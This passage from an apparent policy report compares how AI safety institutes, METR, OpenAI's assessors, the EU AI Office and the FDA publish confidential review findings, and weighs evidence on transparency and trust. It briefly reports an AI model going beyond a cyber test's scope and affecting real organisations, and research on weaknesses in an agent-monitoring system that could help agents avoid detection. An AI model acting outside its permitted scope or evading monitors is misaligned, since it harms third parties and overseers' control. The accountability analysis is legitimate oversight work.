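Supporters of voluntary testing can reply that a willing developer gives more than a law could require. In July, the companies let the institute run its tests with their hacking filters switched off. A cooperative company can also explain an odd result over the phone and repair a weakness quickly. OpenAI did so within one business day for a weakness in ChatGPT Agent. A company under a legal duty might hand over the minimum and have lawyers check every answer.

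Anthropic and the institute also kept cooperating after the August report. On 23 October, the day the institute published its follow-up, Anthropic released its own account, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It confirmed that Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

This is good evidence that cooperation can work, but it does not show that compulsion would work worse, because neither the British nor the American institute has ever had the power to compel access. A law could set a minimum and leave companies free to offer more, though some might then stop at the minimum.

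### The launch of Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, the first time it had left the UK AI Security Institute out before a launch. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) described it as a model with relaxed safeguards, open only to approved partners. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reported that Anthropic had designed it for cybersecurity and the life sciences, two of the fields that most concern the institute.

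Anthropic announced that only "a set of US organisations" could use the model, and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad. This implied that the institute did not have the model, but Anthropic did not say so directly. The Financial Times reported the omission about a week after the launch. The Cabinet Office replied that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic", which left open whether it had received the model. Later in September the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it had not.

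No British rule appears to have obliged Anthropic, the institute or ministers to disclose any of this. The government's published memorandum with Anthropic makes no specific promise of early access. On 8 July AI minister Kanishka Narayan had told Parliament that the institute received early access to recent "core" frontier models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but his statement did not guarantee future access. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but not to name evaluators they left out.

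Without the newspaper report, the institute's silence on Mythos 5.1 would have looked normal to most people, because the institute often publishes nothing about models it has tested.

### The American request

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). A senior administration official told Politico that the aim was to make sure American systems were secure before partners received them. The official said that the developers were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model".

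The request concerned the order of testing, so the UK institute could in principle still have tested before release, but it might have had little time. The American review can take up to 30 days under Executive Order 14409, and a developer in a hurry might launch soon afterwards, before the institute finished its more thorough tests.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) repeated the newspaper's account that Narayan had lobbied for the change behind the scenes. Butcher wrote that the White House had "ordered" companies to stop sharing models, whereas Politico and Reuters described a request. An order would need a legal basis, and nobody has publicly identified one.

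Much of this story depends on people who did not give their names.

| Claim | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|
| The UK institute did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | De Zoete, by name |
| The White House asked for American tests first | An unnamed person familiar with the matter and an unnamed senior US official, to Politico; an unnamed British official, to Bloomberg |
| The reason was the security of American systems | The same unnamed US official |
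| Anthropic left out the UK institute because of the request | An inference; Anthropic mentioned working with the US government but did not explain the omission |
| The administration dropped the request | The Telegraph; US officials, OpenAI and Anthropic gave Reuters no immediate comment |

Evidence for the request is fairly strong, because officials in both governments described it. The request's link to Mythos 5.1 is plausible but less certain, because the published accounts do not date the request and the model launched more than three weeks before Politico's story.

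A less generous explanation is that Anthropic was punishing the institute for its August report. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026) noted that Anthropic had neither explained the exclusion nor linked it to those findings. Only the timing supports this theory. The company limited the model to American organisations generally, and was still publishing alongside the institute in October.

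If the American request was the cause, the institute's access depends on Washington as well as on developers, and tact towards Anthropic would not have got it the model. Developers may also find such a request hard to refuse. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, reported that CNBC's unnamed sources had said in July that the US government was deciding who got early access to new models, though the White House called the arrangement voluntary. Ruberry (2026), in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*, described British fears that Washington would become the only reviewer of frontier models.

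### What the UK institute has tested since

The institute kept some access in September. De Zoete said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. OpenAI launched that model on 3 September, two days after Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1. The institute's early testing is hard to reconcile with a strict American policy covering "every" new model, unless US agencies had already finished with Astra or the request came later. The institute published its critical findings about Astra's supply-chain attacks later that month.

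It is less clear whether the UK institute got access to the next launches. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), citing Politico, treated these as models the institute would not get, but neither company answered ITPro's questions. The reports establish that the White House asked for a delay, but not that British staff never saw the three models.

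GPT-6 Astra seems to be the only model launched since Mythos 5.1 that the institute has publicly confirmed testing before release. The institute's October study covered Mythos 5, an older model. According to the Telegraph, the reversal restored access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The institute does not appear to have announced which models it has received, or whether Mythos 5.1 was among them.

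### The British debate about a testing law

Before the September omission, ministers defended the voluntary system but did not commit to keeping it. In August 2026, after the institute's incident report, eWEEK reported that Narayan stood by voluntary testing but declined to rule out legislation. The minister had told Parliament in July that a law could eventually be part of the government's approach.

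In October the government proposed a narrower change. Narayan planned to amend the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to tighten the rules on how companies running critical infrastructure report AI-related security breaches. The rules would apply to companies that use AI and would not give the institute access to any model. In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, Breese (2026) found the government struggling to agree how far its rules should go and which risks they should address.

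The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee went further in *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November. The report lists ten gaps in British protection against AI risks, including the lack of legal powers to access models, of independent checks on safety claims, of safety evidence before release and of a power to stop. The committee argued that AI will not spread through the economy unless people trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust.

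In a BBC interview on 6 December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected a law requiring independent tests. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) gave two reasons: companies in the United States and China build most frontier models, which limits what Britain can achieve alone, and Britain might lose access to those models if it passed such a law. The interview followed "a week of warnings from MI6 and the prime minister" (Constantin, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, 2026). Prime Minister Andy Burnham had told a committee of senior MPs on 30 November that nations must together insist on human control of AI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

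Reynolds's prediction is reasonable, but the events of 2026 only partly support it. Britain went without Mythos 5.1 while it had no testing law, so staying voluntary did not secure access. A law would not have secured it either if the US government had objected, since a British statute could not have overridden the June export controls, for example. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, which would put pressure on companies that want British customers. But if a company decided the British market was not worth the trouble, Britain would lose access, as Reynolds fears. The EU already has legal powers to evaluate such models, so Britain would not be the first to legislate.

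A law on access would also have to settle what the institute is entitled to test. eWEEK noted that lawmakers would have to choose between the base model and an agent with tools, credentials and a network connection. The July incidents involved agents, so testing limited to the base model would have missed that behaviour. Parliament would also have to set a minimum testing period and decide whether developers must supply versions without filters. The law would need a separate rule for models that a company uses only internally, or offers only to selected partners as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1. A duty that began only at general release would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 in September.

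An access law could still leave every result secret. A separate law on publication could bind the institute without requiring anything from foreign companies. For example, Parliament could require the institute to publish a summary within a fixed time after a model's release, and let developers request cuts but not block the report. Reynolds's objection has less force against a publication law, although companies could still respond by offering fewer models for testing if access stayed voluntary.

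A much smaller duty would have covered the September case. The institute could be required to state, soon after each major launch, whether it had received the model beforehand. The model's existence would already be public, so a yes or no would reveal no trade secret and would give attackers little help. Developers might dislike being listed as having refused, but they could add their reasons, including a request from their own government.

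## How do other reviewers of confidential material publish their findings?

Like the British and American institutes, other reviewers see companies' confidential information and must decide what to tell the public. Private evaluators examine AI models under contract. The European Union's AI Office has the legal power to demand access to models, and the US drug regulator reads companies' confidential files before it lets them sell a medicine. Their rules differ on who may publish, who may cut text and for what reasons, how long publication can be delayed, and whether the public learns that a review took place.

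### METR at Anthropic

METR is a nonprofit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' own risk reports. Under its earlier terms with Anthropic, the company could veto the review or redact any part of it, as disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made small changes to wording and methods after hearing from the company, but kept all their conclusions.

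Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that Anthropic's models posed a low risk of catastrophe in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than the company's safeguards. Reading the full version of Anthropic's risk report persuaded them that some risks were higher, and the company's monitoring weaker, than the public version implied. They recommended that Anthropic publish four pieces of information it had removed. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, called their review harsh.

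SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, worked under a similar veto. It received an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of extra material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months. In July 2026 SecureBio publicly agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4.6 added a very small but real risk of catastrophe from known chemical and biological weapons. For new kinds of weapon, both judged the risk low but quite uncertain. The UK institute withheld its biology findings from both joint reports of 2024, but SecureBio's review shows that a reviewer can publish a broad verdict on this subject without the dangerous details.

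Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's publications in October, but it can still require redactions within categories set in advance, such as confidential intellectual property, and it decides what information falls within them. METR may publish its opinion of the redactions and describe the access it received. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the team's six members had company equipment and desks. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower rights to publish.

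Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and, in most cases, the architecture of its models from the METR team. It reasons that evaluators also work with rival companies, and that architecture seldom matters for judging risk. Evaluators can also be targets for theft. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

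Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which government examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. However, METR has less power than bank examiners, because Anthropic admits it by choice and a bank cannot refuse its examiners. METR also has much more freedom to publish, since bank examiners normally keep their reports secret.

### What Anthropic cut in November

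METR's next publications showed how the terms worked in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, conducted about 15 interviews and studied internal data. METR took no payment, though it had free use of Anthropic's models.

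METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. On one index that combines many tests, Anthropic's scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Readers can see these figures, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. It told METR that it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

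For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the set categories it had announced three weeks earlier. The work began two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. METR could freely state its main conclusions. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

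A committee of MPs then tried to see the redacted material, and its chair, Liam Byrne, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. White did not offer in the letter to let the MPs read the material privately.

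The redactions did not remove every unwelcome finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day under the same redaction rights, agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

METR has also found ways to make a company's influence visible. In March 2026, METR (2026) read the full text of an Anthropic report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and publicly assessed the redactions, including their scope and Anthropic's reasons for them. In May, when Anthropic planned changes to another risk report, METR (2026) published both its original review and an updated one, with an appendix on the differences. Readers of the 2024 joint reports could not tell whether a developer had seen the text in advance.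 A short statement like METR's would have made this clear, with little effort from the institutes.

However, disclosing that evidence is missing does not replace it. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, published before these redactions, Cotra (2026) argued that the public needs the evidence as well as a reviewer's judgment. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to check, so two competent reviewers could interpret the same material differently. METR, for example, acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The argument for publishing the evidence is weaker for a simple test score, because experts can agree on whether a model found a hidden file even when they disagree about what that means for real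 attacks.

### OpenAI's assessors

OpenAI has let outside groups evaluate early versions of its models since GPT-4. In response to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it wrote that its system cards include findings from the US and UK institutes and private testers "where possible and relevant". OpenAI evidently decides what is relevant, so a system card is not a reliable record of what the testers found.

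The testers can publish too. METR's published account of its 2025 evaluation of GPT-5 contained redactions. When a reader asked what they were, Sato, a METR employee, listed details of an "assurance checklist", some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions or tone. Readers cannot confirm this, but unlike most readers of government test reports, they know what kind of material is missing.

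In mid-November 2026, OpenAI set out newer terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It has agreements with four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Although a request to delay is weaker than a veto, an assessor that hopes to work on the next model has the same reason to accommodate the company as a government institute does.

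METR and Redwood Research took about six weeks to publish their investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. They took longer to publish their findings on weaknesses in the system that OpenAI was using in July to monitor its AI agents, releasing them on 22 October. Those weaknesses could have helped an agent avoid detection, so a delay of some months was reasonable if OpenAI used it to fix them.

ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI fired three safety researchers in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, wrote that the company had objected to how he communicated with METR and that "talking to METR" was his job. OpenAI replied that an investigation had found the three violated clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

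### Whether outsiders know that a private review took place

METR sometimes publishes a summary of its pre-deployment evaluation the day the developer announces the model. It did so for GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June 2026, when OpenAI previewed the GPT-5.6 model family, and for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, when Anthropic released it. The UK institute has not publicly confirmed whether it tested Opus 5.5.

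METR's list of publications leaves out any reviews it kept private, though. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. The most restricted level includes the developer's name when METR is working on an unreleased model. Only the researchers directly involved know the name, and they use a code name instead, as the UK institute's staff do.

In a pilot exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each developer, and the developers approved which non-public facts it could use in a single public report. METR gave them a week's notice before publication and a "silent exit option", which let them withdraw without the public hearing about it. This option probably made it easier for developers to join, but it also means readers can't tell whether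 a company missing from the report had a bad result, changed its mind or never took part.

METR repeats the exercise on a schedule that is not tied to product launches. The two institutes have no publicly known equivalent for models that a company uses only internally.

### The EU AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the EU's AI Act for general-purpose models. Unlike the British and American institutes, it can evaluate a model without an invitation. Article 92 of the Act allows this if the developer's documents are not enough to show whether the company is complying, or to investigate "systemic risks", meaning large-scale harms from the most capable models. The office must first consult the European Artificial Intelligence Board, which represents the member states.

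The Commission can demand access through the model's API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the work. Its request must state the legal basis, the purpose and a deadline. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The developers' duties and the confidentiality rules had begun a year earlier, although companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were already on the market by then into compliance.

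Article 78's confidentiality rules require the Commission and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to protect trade secrets and source code, public and national security, and the conduct of inspections and investigations. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it once they have finished with it. The protection for trade secrets has exceptions, taken from an earlier EU directive, for cases such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

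Neither article requires the office to publish an evaluation or to announce that it has carried one out. The Act does require the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so outsiders should be able to see which models face the strictest rules, but not which of them the office has examined. Anyone can request the Commission's documents under a separate EU regulation. The Commission can refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest justifies it. That test resembles the British one for commercial information.

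Most of what the public can read will therefore come from the developers. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign and follow it can use it to show that they are complying with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft have signed. Under the code's safety chapter, a developer gives the AI Office a full report on each of its most capable models, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market.

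The public gets a summary at most. Developers promise to publish one only where it is necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risks. The summary must give a high-level description of the safeguards and the results of the risk assessment, but developers may remove commercially sensitive information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. A developer need not publish a summary for a model that is as safe as an earlier model it has already assessed.

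The code is more precise about independent researchers who study a model after release. Developers promise not to delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days unless there are exceptional circumstances, such as when publication would materially increase a systemic risk. None of the published American or British agreements sets such a limit. An institute could adopt the same rule for its own reports, counting from the day it tells the developer what it found.

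### The US drug regulator

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug in the United States. Companies give the agency their manufacturing methods and trial data, and federal law makes it a crime for FDA staff to reveal trade secrets. The same law does not authorise the agency to withhold trade secrets from Congress, so a congressional committee investigating a drug has a better chance of seeing the evidence than Byrne's committee had of seeing METR's report.

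The FDA says little about an application while reviewing it. Under its regulations, it generally does not acknowledge that an application exists unless the company has already made this public. Some drugs get an open hearing before a decision, where outside advisers discuss the evidence and the FDA can release a summary of it.

In 2007, Congress required the FDA to post its review documents online within 30 days after approving a drug with a new active ingredient. The agency must also post a summary of the review within 48 hours after approval, unless the summary needs redactions. The summary must cover each scientific discipline's conclusions, any disagreements with the company or among the reviewers, and how the agency resolved them. The FDA removes trade secrets and confidential commercial information, such as manufacturing details, but still publishes its judgment of whether the drug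 works and what harm it does.

Under another clause in that law, a scientific review is the reviewer's work, and neither the reviewer nor a manager may alter it once it is final. Critics of the US institute fear that officials could change or mute its findings. The institute's published documents give its staff no similar protection.

When the FDA turns down an application in its present form, it sends the company a "complete response letter" explaining why. Until 2025 it rarely published these letters, so the public usually had to rely on what the company chose to announce. A study in the medical journal BMJ by Lurie, Chahal and colleagues (2015) compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases covered only 14% of the separate criticisms and requests in the letters, and 11 letters had no press release. Seven letters reported higher death rates among treated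 patients, but only one press release mentioned this.

In July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 past letters, mostly about drugs it had since approved. That September it added 89 about pending or withdrawn applications and announced that it would publish new letters soon after sending them. It redacts confidential commercial information before publishing them. No statute required the change, so a later commissioner could reverse it, much as an instruction ended the US institute's reports.

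The study of press releases gives reason to be wary of system cards, which are often the only public account of a government test. A developer summarising an institute's findings about its own model has the same incentive to leave out criticism as a drug company announcing a rejection. Outsiders cannot check whether AI developers leave out as much, because the institutes' full findings are secret. Researchers could study the drug companies only because the rejection letters existed and some of the researchers worked at the FDA. Turner and colleagues likewise needed the FDA's files to find the missing antidepressant trials.

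### The arrangements compared

The table compares the two institutes with the other reviewers. The entries for Anthropic and OpenAI list the terms the companies announced in October and November 2026.

| Reviewer | Who may publish? | Who may cut text, and on what grounds? | How long can publication wait? | Does the public learn of a review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | The institute, which aims to publish "a select portion" | The institute, for proprietary, sensitive or security information; developers' rights unknown | No published limit | Sometimes; there is no full list |
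| US institute | The institute, but officials told it to pause in June 2026 | Terms unpublished; the law forbids staff to reveal trade secrets | No published limit | Sometimes; NIST gave only a total in May 2026 |
| METR at Anthropic | METR, without the company's approval | Anthropic, within set categories; METR can comment on the cuts | No veto; no fixed limit known | Yes, once METR publishes |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Each assessor | OpenAI, for confidential information | OpenAI can request a delay; no fixed limit known | OpenAI has named the four assessors |
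| EU AI Office | The office, but it has no duty to; developers publish summaries under the code | The office must protect trade secrets, security and investigations | No deadline for the office; 30 business days in most cases for independent researchers | Not necessarily |
| FDA | The FDA, which must publish after approving a new drug | The FDA, for trade secrets and confidential commercial information | 30 days after approval of a drug with a new active ingredient | Yes after approval, and often after rejection since 2025 |

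METR's terms would be the easiest for the institutes to copy, since both kinds of reviewer depend on a developer's consent. But METR's duties come mainly from its contracts, while an American official who reveals a company's secrets can go to prison. The US institute would need each developer's written consent to publish, and the White House could still order it to stop. The institutes also test for dangers, such as nuclear weapons, where the evidence may be classified. METR can criticise a company for redacting too much, but an official could hardly criticise an intelligence agency for that.

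The EU comparison fails because the AI Office has more power than the British and American institutes. It can threaten a fine where they can only ask, so it does not have to agree to stay quiet in return for access. It also checks whether companies obey a law, which gives it reasons to stay quiet during a case that a research institute does not have. The Act applies to models that companies place on the EU market, and it is unclear how far Article 92 would help the office examine a model before launch or one that a company never sells in Europe. The office's powers are only four months old, so it is too early to judge how it will use its discretion.

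The FDA is the most attractive comparison but the least exact. A drug company needs approval before it can sell, so it cannot respond to an embarrassing review by refusing the next one. It also has patents, and for a drug with a new active ingredient the law usually gives it five years before a generic competitor can rely on its trial data. Publication therefore harms a drug company less than it would harm an AI developer, whose main protection is secrecy. Trial results also rarely help anyone cause harm, whereas a detailed account of how a model broke into a network might. The FDA normally takes six months or more to review a drug, while an institute may have a few weeks with a model that the developer could change the day after release.

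## Does confidential review with selective publication earn public trust?

After approving a new drug, the FDA must publish its reviewers' reasoning. The British and American AI institutes have no such duty, so people must decide how much to trust them based on the part of their work that is public. That trust could be higher or lower than an institute deserves.

### Getting trust and deserving it

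In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill argued that a good audit is useful because it reveals who is trustworthy and who is not. An audit that encourages people to trust the untrustworthy is not worth having. Her example of misplaced trust was the professional investors who gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff. Misplaced mistrust also does damage. Some British and German parents refused the MMR vaccine and left their children exposed to measles, a greater risk than the vaccine.

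Opinion polls cannot show who deserves trust. In a 2007 poll that O'Neill cited, 90% of British respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% trusted journalists, but attitudes to a whole profession do not help a patient judge a particular doctor. A poll on who should test AI would have the same weakness, since a majority could favour a government institute without knowing anything about its work. People need evidence that the institute is honest, competent and reliable, and they need to know what motivates it.

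An institute can keep a developer's secrets and still deserve trust if its public claims are true and somebody can check them. In *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (O'Neill, 2002), excerpts from her BBC Reith Lectures, O'Neill called deception "the real enemy of trust" and pointed out that patients trust doctors who keep confidences. She also warned that authors who expect the public to read a document may leave out whatever is awkward. People can trust a claim sensibly when they can trace it to its source and check it, which they cannot do if an institute publishes nothing.

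In *The Transparency President?* (2009), the legal scholar Cary Coglianese distinguished two kinds of transparency. "Fishbowl" transparency lets outsiders watch what officials do, for example by publishing records of their meetings. "Reasoned" transparency requires officials to explain their decisions, including the facts they relied on and why they rejected the alternatives. Coglianese argued that officials under constant observation may stop voicing doubts or asking basic questions, and that businesses share less with a government that would pass their secrets to competitors. A duty to give reasons can still discipline officials who need some secrecy.

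For an AI institute, fishbowl transparency would mean releasing every test log and every email to a developer. Reasoned transparency would mean explaining what staff tested, what they concluded and why they withheld the rest. The UK institute did not practice reasoned transparency in 2024, when it announced that it was withholding its biology findings from the joint reports but did not say why.

### Does openness make people more trusting?

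Researchers have tested the effect of giving reasons directly. De Fine Licht, Naurin and colleagues (2011), in *Does transparency generate legitimacy?*, asked upper secondary students to read about a school conference at which teachers, students and the head made rules on mobile phones and complaints against teachers. An earlier draft, *Open Procedures and public legitimacy* (de Fine Licht and Naurin, 2010), describes the five versions of the story, which the researchers assigned at random:

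- The conference met behind closed doors and announced only its decisions.
- It met behind closed doors, and its members explained their reasons afterwards.
- It explained its reasons, and students could also watch the meeting by web camera.
- Students could watch, and they read an extract in which members argued respectfully and considered each other's points.
- Students could watch, and they read an extract in which members bargained and made threats.

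Students then rated how fair the procedure was, and closed doors without reasons scored lowest. A closed meeting followed by reasons scored about as well as a meeting they could have watched or one where they saw the bargaining. Only a meeting where they saw respectful discussion scored higher. Officials can therefore gain much of the benefit of openness by explaining their decisions afterwards, and showing the full process helps only if the public likes what it sees.

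Openness can also lower trust. In a second experiment, adults read newspaper articles about a decision to stop funding fertility treatment and spend the money on psychiatric care for adolescents. Readers who learned only of the decision trusted health care institutions more than readers who also learned who had made it and how. De Fine Licht and Naurin suggest that people dislike seeing officials weigh something precious against a budget, even when the choice is necessary. A report that a developer released a model even though it gives slight help with weapons may provoke the same discomfort, because it describes a similar trade-off.

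The closest evidence on bodies like the institutes comes from the Netherlands. Grimmelikhuijsen, Herkes and colleagues, in *Can decision transparency increase citizen trust in regulatory agencies?* (2019), surveyed 1,546 people representative of Dutch adults. Each read about the regulator of schools, health care or financial markets. Some read only general information, while others read about a decision on whether to punish a rule-breaker, and some of these were also told how or why the regulator had made it. Reading about the decision raised trust in the schools and health regulators but not in the financial one, and giving reasons had an extra effect only for schools. With 15 combinations of regulator and text, each group had only about 100 people, so the study could easily have missed a small effect.

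Petersen, Bor and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines*, ran preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, about half American and half Danish, to compare vague, reassuring messages with messages that openly described a vaccine's good or bad features. Open statements about bad features made people less willing to take the vaccine but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague messages did not make people more willing, and they lowered trust and strengthened belief in conspiracy theories. Petersen's explanation, given in Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, is that people who hear a vague message suspect that someone is misleading them.

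Other studies have broadly similar findings. The Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health summarises a British trial from April 2021 in which readers found a balanced account of a vaccine's risks and benefits no less trustworthy than a persuasive one, and those with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people reported that official communication had made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. Of those 265 people, about 91% blamed messages they could not understand and about 61% felt that key information was missing. These are people's own explanations, so they are weaker evidence than an experiment.

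An American case shows that admitting uncertainty helps only when the uncertainty is real. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stopped emphasizing the scientific consensus on vaccines and autism and began emphasizing uncertainty, although the research was fairly clear-cut (University of Copenhagen, 2026). Researchers showed versions of the CDC's website to 2,989 American adults. Those who read the revised message were less willing to be vaccinated and generally trusted the agency less, according to a press release from BNITM, a German institute for tropical medicine. An AI institute that overstated its doubts about a clear finding might also lose trust.

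None of these experiments concerned AI, and they measured how people reacted to something they had just read, so they cannot show what happens when an agency stays silent for years. Their most useful finding may be Petersen's, that candour increased trust in the authority but reduced acceptance of the vaccine. If the same happened with AI, the institute would gain trust from a critical report and the developer would lose customers, yet the developer decides whether the institute sees its next model.

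Trust gained this way may also be undeserved. De Fine Licht and Naurin point out that officials who control their own disclosures can stage them. After television cameras entered meetings of EU ministers, a former commissioner observed that the unfilmed lunches beforehand grew much longer. An institute could likewise publish carefully chosen reasons and settle the difficult questions by telephone. The institutes therefore need to meet standards that do not depend on how the public feels about them.

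### Five tests of public accountability

The UK institute has had such a standard since 2023. In its founding paper, the UK government wrote that governments should provide "publicly accountable evaluations" of AI systems because most testing of advanced models took place inside the companies that built them, where neither governments nor anyone else could verify the results. It wanted outside evaluations "independent of commercial pressures" and promised to communicate clearly what those evaluations could not show.

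The government did not define "publicly accountable", but the phrase implies at least that the institute answers for its work to the public as well as to ministers. Five tests follow from that.

**The public knows that a test took place.** Nobody can ask for an account of work they have never heard of.

**The institute sets its publication rule before it sees the results.** A tester who decides what to publish afterward can leave out whatever embarrasses the developer, the government or the tester.

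**The tester controls the text.** If a company or a minister can rewrite a finding, readers get the company's or minister's opinion under the tester's name. The tester can still correct errors and remove dangerous details.

The public cannot read the unpublished part of a review, so someone independent must be able to check it. In her Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that real accountability depends on independent judges with enough time and experience to assess the evidence.

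**Findings have visible consequences**, such as a repair, a delayed launch or the developer's stated reason for going ahead. De Fine Licht and Naurin warn that people who learn about a problem and see no way to act on it may become frustrated and trust officials less.

These tests may be stricter than ministers intended. The institute has no say over releases, so the test on consequences requires only that the public can see what the developer did.

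| Test | UK institute | US institute |
|---|---|---|
| The public knows that a test took place | Partly. It has given totals and named some models, but has published no full list | Rarely for American models. It gave a total of more than 40 evaluations in May 2026 |
| The rule for publishing is fixed beforehand | No. It aims to publish "a select portion" | No, except that it has instructions to publish on Chinese models |
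| The tester controls the text | Probably, but its terms with developers are secret | No. Officials told it to pause its reports in June 2026 |
| Someone independent can check the unpublished part | Only in part, when the US institute works on the same model | Only in part, when the UK institute works on the same model |
| Findings have visible consequences | Sometimes, when developers describe repairs | Sometimes, when developers describe repairs |

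The UK institute does best on control over the text of its reports. It published critical findings about Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra while depending on both companies for access. But no known law prevents ministers from blocking its reports, and they could probably do so with an instruction, as American officials did.

The American rule on Chinese models is clear, but it gives the public less reason to trust the institute. Staff publish the flaws of foreign models and say little about the domestic ones that most Americans use. Every report may be accurate, and the published data make many figures easy to examine, but readers still have reason to ask whether the institute exists to inform them or to promote American companies.

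Both institutes rely on developers to tell the public what happened as a result of testing, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. Neither institute has published a regular record of which findings led to a change, so outsiders cannot tell whether these cases are typical.

Readers therefore have good reason to believe most of what the UK institute publishes about a model, within the limits it describes, but almost no reason to be reassured when it publishes nothing. The American reports of 2024 deserve similar confidence, though officials have since removed the US institute's freedom to publish comparable ones.

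### What confidentiality achieves

Defenders of confidential review can reply that it is meant to make models safer and does so whether or not the public hears about it. When OpenAI repaired the weaknesses that British testers had found in its biological safeguards, users benefited even if they had never heard of the institute. Confidentiality may also keep developers willing to hand over versions without safeguards. Coglianese's point about business secrets and O'Neill's about doctors both support this.

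This is a strong argument for keeping attack methods, weapons questions and unrepaired flaws secret, but it does not justify hiding a test's existence once the model is on sale, or withholding the reasons for publishing nothing. Confidential review can protect people without giving them any evidence that it does, so they cannot tell a good institute from an idle one.

### Full reports for government, summaries for the public

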